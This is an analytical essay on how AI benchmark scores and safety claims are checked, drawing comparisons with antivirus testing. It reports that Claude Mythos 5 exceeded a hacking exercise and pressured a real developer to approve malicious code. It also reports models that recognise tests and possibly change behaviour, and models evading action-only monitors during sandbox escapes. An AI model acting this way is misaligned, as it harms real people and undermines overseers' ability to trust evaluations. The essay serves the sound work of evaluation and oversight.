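Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner probably got lucky. On average, the best of 50 equal variants scores about 2.2 standard errors above its true level. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal from 50% to 51.6%. LMArena said that the figure of more than 100 points in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation with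 an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The effect is larger with fewer votes. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 equal variants gains about 20 points by luck.

LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little to a model's score once enough people have voted. It also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. But "better" means more popular with voters, and customers benefit only if the developer releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do. LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's place on the leaderboard.

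Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere Labs, and Cohere enters its own models. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It promised to state that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. New votes remove the effect of luck, but they do not show whether the tested model is the one offered to the public. LMArena could check that for Llama 4 by testing the public download, much as an antivirus laboratory buys a product anonymously. A tester who can reach a model only through its developer's servers cannot make this check.

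Settings can matter as much as the version. Reiter (2025) describes an outside rerun of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, that scored much lower than OpenAI's own run. OpenAI had adapted the test in a way that Reiter thought "could perhaps be justified", but that made comparison with other models meaningless. Favourable settings are less of a problem for a capability claim than for a ranking. If o1 really fixed the bugs with OpenAI's set-up, it has that capability, and a customer with the same set-up could benefit. To rank o1 against a rival, a tester would have to give both models equally good settings.

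### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a published benchmark can easily end up in the training data. A model's score on that benchmark then partly measures memorization, as with malware detectors.

Errors in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, provide an accidental check for leaked answers. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. Even a model with perfect knowledge would disagree with the answer key on most of the faulty questions, so a score of 98% would suggest that a model had learned the key's mistakes. Reported scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. None is high enough to reveal leakage this way, but a model could have memorised some of the answers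 and stayed below the limit.

Training on similar questions can also raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that adding Chatbot Arena data to a model's training improved its performance by 112% in one experiment. LMArena objected that the experiment measured this on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge, and not on the Arena itself. The objection is correct, so nobody should expect the same gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer with access to Arena data can do much better on a related test. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the claim. Practising on real users' questions may make a model more useful to those users, but the score is then a weaker guide to how it handles other work.

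Newly written questions solve part of the problem. Visitors to the Arena submit new ones every day, so a model can't have memorised them all, although it can still learn what voters tend to like. A private test also prevents memorisation, as long as the developer never sees the questions. But outsiders can't check it for faulty questions like those found in MMLU, so they have to trust whoever wrote it.

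### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, did not know that OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and to nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which OpenAI said scored about 25% on the benchmark.

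Bitdefender also paid for a test in which it did well, but AV-Comparatives disclosed this in its report. The FrontierMath arrangement was worse because the public learned late that OpenAI was the sponsor, and OpenAI had the answers. There is no evidence that OpenAI misused them. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but, according to The Decoder, said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems held back from OpenAI.

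Epoch AI was still preparing this holdout set of 50 problems. Besiroglu called it "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch AI said that OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. Withholding only the solutions is weaker protection, since a company with enough mathematicians could solve the problems itself, but it is still much better than a verbal promise alone.

Fifty problems are also too few to reveal moderate score inflation. Suppose a model solves 25% of the other 250 problems and the holdout problems are equally hard. The test would have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference only if the model's true success rate on the holdout were about 8% or lower. A holdout of this size could reveal that a model had memorised most of its answers, but not that its score was a few points too high.

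Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It is allowed to test any developer's model on the 300 problems and publish the result, but it can't share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI's rivals therefore can't prepare with the same material, and independent researchers can't repeat the test.

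The doubts about o3's score now matter less for judging what AI can do in mathematics. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's newest models have produced results on open mathematical problems. Nobody had solved them, so no solutions could have leaked into the training data. Open problems are an excellent test of whether a model can do original mathematics, but a poor measure of how often it succeeds unless the developer also reports the problems it failed to solve.

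### A simulated network that two models broke into

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can attack them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far. Unlike an earlier network, it had strong security controls and no planted way in.

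Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". Its earlier tests had also quickly become outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a model then completed it in six of ten attempts, and a second network, which no model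 had solved before, in three of ten.

A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%, by the formula used earlier for perfect scores. GPT-6 Astra's result also depends on why some runs did not finish. Leaving out a run that stopped because of a computer fault is reasonable, but a run that used up its budget without success should count as a failure.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records on Zero Energy, so success rates there can't show how much the next OpenAI model improves on them. The network can still measure speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. AISI also plans to test models from other companies, so the network can show when they catch up. It can also show when open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. In 2025, AISI estimated that these were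 six to ten months behind the leading models in cyber tests.

A test with several levels of difficulty stays useful for longer as models improve. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so the evaluation can still measure progress. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the levels don't quite match how difficult the challenges are for a model. Test designers may also misjudge how long their top level will stay useful.

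### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

For an attacker who can retry unnoticed, the success rate matters mainly because it affects the cost. If GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in only one run in ten, at $168 a run, each success would have cost about $1,680 on average, which is still cheap. The rate matters more when a customer wants to rely on a model for everyday work. A detector that caught one attack in ten would be nearly useless. A bookkeeping program that is right one time in ten has shown that it can do the task, but nobody would pay for it.

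A success shows only what the model did under the test conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The error makes the result weaker evidence about the network AISI designed. A security team might have detected and stopped the attack, or might have missed it, as the government services provider in CISA's exercise did.

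Failures are harder to interpret. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Their performance kept rising as they used more computing power during the test, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails may therefore have needed only more computing power. It may also have had poor tools or instructions, or have recognised the test and held back. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not break into Zero Energy with the resources AISI gave it.

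The claim that a model can't do something resembles a security vendor's claim that nothing gets past its product. One counterexample refutes either claim, and failed attempts can only make it more likely. Claims about what models can't do also go out of date quickly. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level security tasks before April 2025, but that Mythos Preview later succeeded in 73% of attempts. A useful claim would state the date, the computing budget, the tools and how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

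### OpenAI's proposal to measure progress by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on any particular task. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

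A model reads a text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and the text has *N* pieces, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

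OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that its latest models score below 0.8. Stanciuc calls these perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be below 1. They must be on a logarithmic scale, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Unlike a benchmark, perplexity does not reach a ceiling when models master a particular set of questions, and developers already use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But it measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes models capable. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn by trial and error to do things such as solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026),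 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also warned that a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Perplexity can miss large differences in capability between models. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. According to Mowshowitz, the published figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. A limit on perplexity would have done little to slow OpenAI in that period, but it would restrict the company more now because its pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3.

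Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the figure transfers so easily, and companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

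A company that proposes a measure may choose one that suits it, as Bitdefender did when it asked for an offline test. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer other measures. But OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing its figures, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in return. The main objections to perplexity don't depend on Anthropic's interests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes the score. Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress and sell no models, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test text. They consider perplexity gameable but support a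 limit on it as one measure among several.

Qihoo and Meta wanted high scores, but a developer facing a limit would want to game the test so that its model looked less capable than it was. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler choice of training data that made predictions worse without making the model less useful. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. This would require far more access than antivirus laboratories have had, and Pachocki's proposal does not name an auditor.

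## Checking AI safety claims in the light of this record

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, far more than any antivirus laboratory gets. The evaluators may well need that access, because the claim that a model is safe enough to use is harder to check than a detection rate or a capability score.

Laboratories can measure a detection rate because malware is plentiful and experts agree on most of the labels. AI safety claims mostly concern harm that has not happened yet, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developer's research or helping a terrorist make a weapon. Nobody can collect 10,000 examples of such harm and count how many the safeguards stop. The claims also have to hold after customers connect the model to tools and data that no tester has seen. Unlike a malware test, a safety test treats the product itself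 as the possible threat, and the product may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Experts also disagree about which behaviour counts as a warning. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

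This could be misalignment, meaning that the model's aims or conduct differ from what its developers intended, or the model could have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because most safety tests are simulations, and a developer who could dismiss bad results for that reason could dismiss nearly all of them, much as a vendor can exclude the files its product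 missed by calling them doubtful.

Anthropic has been tempted to do something similar. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint about the company's letter to Congress on other incidents, in which Claude had broken into real systems. In the letter, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the test. Anthropic later backed away from that description, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

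### What a clean run says about rare events

Suppose a model carries out 10 million tasks a day and does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000. That makes 100 harmful acts a day, yet a tester who tries 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing none. By the 3/*n* rule for perfect scores, 1,000 clean tests support only a claim that the rate is below 0.3%, which would allow up to 30,000 harmful acts a day. Supporting a claim of "less than one in 100,000" would take about 300,000 clean tests, and "less than one in 10 million" would take about 30 million.

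This assumes that the tester recognises every harmful act. If the tester notices only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*s* × *n*). If half go unnoticed, 1,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of only 0.6%.

Testers can learn more from each test by building situations in which a misaligned model would be most likely to misbehave. If the model behaves well in a thousand such tests, its rate of misbehavior in ordinary work is probably well below 0.3%. How far below depends on whether the testers thought of the right situations, which the formula doesn't measure.

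Small tests can miss even common behaviour. If Mythos 5 exceeds its instructions in 9 of every 43 runs, a tester who does only ten runs has about a 10% chance of missing it.

A search of past records can also miss incidents because it leaves out some of the records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases where Claude had got into real systems, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others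 of similar or worse severity.

The second search is much better evidence than the first, partly because it found all four cases already known. But that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 53%. All four cases also came from tests built by the same partner company, so they may have been easier to find together than four unrelated incidents. The missing transcripts came to light because an outside evaluator was going to receive them, which suggests that outside evaluation can help even before the evaluator reads anything.

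### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it runs to 186 pages, covers February to July and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved in certain situations.

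In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the company's internal version, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

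METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 1% chance of being capable of succeeding, and a 50% chance of evading monitoring if it tries. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable, the risk rises to 2.5% although nothing else has changed. METR has doubts about the first and third numbers and bases its confidence on the second, which is the most likely to change with the next model. The review is therefore weak evidence about how safe Anthropic's later models are.

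Some of the evidence METR saw made Anthropic look worse. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from examples in the internal report that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Unpublished test results for Evolv's weapon scanners also made Evolv look worse, but those were released by mistake, whereas Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion. Readers can't see the examples, so they have to trust METR about how bad the monitoring was and why this did not change its overall view.

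METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which claimed that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the claim based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. The report cited a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that this risk was still low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

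In each of these reviews, and in a pilot in 2025, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating. The risk may have been low every time, but nobody can calculate METR's miss rate, because there is no set of models known to be dangerous on which to test its methods. A partial substitute would be to train models with a hidden flaw and see how often evaluators find it, much as a laboratory tests a malware detector on known malware. Flaws planted on purpose may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so a good result would still leave some doubt.

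### What evaluators can see and what they can publish

| | A laboratory's public test | METR's October review | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester examined | the finished product, from outside | Anthropic's internal risk report | an internal risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Could the company stop publication? | rarely | yes, but it did not | not of the main conclusions |
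| What the company removed | usually nothing | nothing | most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had less access in the October review than in its pilot a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, written answers and interviews with staff. In some respects the October reviewers also had less access than an antivirus laboratory, which runs the product itself. But a laboratory that tests a product from outside would learn almost nothing about a developer's monitoring, training or unreleased models.

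Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in the company's offices with its equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can still remove sensitive details.

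METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is sensible, since publishing research methods could worsen the risk under review, but it also suits a company with competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

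Evaluators with deep access find it hard to publish all their evidence. NSS Labs could publish its test of CrowdStrike's product partly because the report contained no trade secrets, whereas METR's evidence consists largely of trade secrets. Other laboratories can also repeat an outside test, but they would need the same access as METR to repeat its tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

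Redactions on this scale can be avoided. In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

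### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test for misalignment in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass nearly all such tests. In the worst case, a tester would have to discard every result in which the model was suspicious. If that removed 960 of 1,000 tests that found no misbehavior, the remaining 40 would support only a claim that the model misbehaves in less than 7.5% of cases, rather than less than 0.3%.

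That is a worst case for two reasons. "Might be" covers a passing thought as well as a firm belief, and the 96% is like a detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate, because it does not show how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If the model suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, it could hardly tell tests from real work, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would behave well nearly all the time.

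A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. Knowing how often a model suspects a test therefore doesn't tell evaluators whether its test results make it look better or worse than it is.

Security testers have already dealt with products that can recognise a test. Two of Qihoo 360's rivals had the names of test laboratories in their code, but a product can recognise a laboratory without changing what it does. Qihoo lost its own awards because of a comparison between the product it had submitted and the one its customers used. The same comparison is harder for a language model, because investigators can't look up a line of code to find out what it does after recognising a test, and customers' conversations are private.

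Anthropic has instead tried to examine the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge scores how far the model's awareness of a test was connected to something it did. For Mythos 5.2, the judge found a link to a concrete choice or action in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This is closer to evidence of changed behaviour than AISI's 96%. But the choice could be trivial, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

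Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when evaluators repeated the AISI test, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have known they were being evaluated. Customers are safer if better training explains the improvement, but if the models recognized the evaluation, the test no longer works.

A tester could check whether obvious signs of a test change a model's behaviour by giving it the same task in two versions, one with those signs and one made as realistic as possible, and choosing between them at random. A clear difference would show that the signs matter. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a model that is suspicious in 96% of cases may identify both versions as tests.

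Another way around the problem is to watch the model in real work, much as a buyer tries a detector in its own network. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as giving them fixed tests. But monitoring is getting harder. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had anticipated in May.

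### Who pays, who sets the standard and who takes part

Antivirus laboratories earn much of their money from the vendors they test. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR looks more independent than most antivirus laboratories, although its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Accenture, another evaluator, is a consultancy that has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so it has more to lose than METR from a harsh verdict.

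Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

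The last objection is the strongest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot dismiss the people sent to examine it. What METR wrote about Anthropic's evidence in May and October does not suggest that its ties have made it timid. Still, METR agreed with the overall rating each time it published criticism. A harder test would come if it found a model too dangerous to use shortly before the company planned to release it.

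AMTSO's weakness was that vendors outnumbered testers among the members who voted on its standard. In AI, evaluators have taken the lead in writing standards. METR (2025) says that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Evaluators have their own interest in generous access, but they are less likely than developers to write rules that make a test easy to pass. Like AMTSO's standard, AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still use a poor test.

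Participation remains largely voluntary. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators and urged its competitors to do the same. It also reports that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that expects bad results can still leave, as vendors were free to do with MITRE's evaluations.

### Rules on outside evaluation and protection for researchers

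The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter whose signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code has two large exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, which is itself a safety claim, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

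California's SB 53, also from 2025, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a rule similar to the one the FTC applied to Evolv's and Workado's advertising. Amodei says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version. The company later shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz, discussing the leaked draft, thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

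Neither approach does much for researchers whom no company has invited. They face the same problem as a laboratory whose antivirus licence forbids testing, except that the laboratory can keep running the program it bought. Most leading AI models run on their developers' servers, so a company can end the research by closing an account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Under a similar promise in the EU code, signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access for monitoring a released model, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting users' confidential data.

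Such a promise would have removed some of the pressure CrowdStrike put on NSS Labs. But the company still decides who gets access, so the promise protects approved evaluators better than unwelcome ones. General legal protection for good-faith research would cover both. It would need limits, because someone trying to get weapon instructions from a model can also claim to be doing research.

### The case against compulsory testing

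In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the campaign group Secure AI Now wants Congress to require regular outside assessments like METR's pilot. Assessors would have access to internal models, and companies would have no right to approve the final report. Participation would no longer be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could not opt out.

But a law that requires testing needs a good test. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk, and models increasingly detect existing tests. A certificate based on a weak test could do harm by reassuring people. Fixed requirements would also become outdated, as AISI's Zero Energy network did.

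Few people can currently assess AI safety claims, too. If a law suddenly required dozens of assessments a year, new firms would appear to meet the demand, and developers would probably choose and pay them. A developer could then shop around for a lenient evaluator, as security vendors can with certifiers. Public funding, or a regulator that assigns the evaluators, would avoid this but add some expense and delay.

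Outside testing can be dangerous. Mythos 5 affected real people during a test in which a government institute had deliberately left internet access on. The four other incidents that Anthropic found happened in tests that an outside partner had built and misconfigured. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, but more evaluators would mean more chances for similar mistakes. More people would also have access to models without safeguards and to information that could help competitors or spies.

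These objections are strong against a law that makes release depend on passing a particular test, but weaker against one that requires developers to give qualified evaluators access under strict security rules and lets the evaluators choose their methods. Such a law could also require every report to state who paid for it, what the evaluators saw and how much the company removed. METR already publishes much of this with Anthropic's agreement, so the law would mainly affect developers that have not agreed to it.
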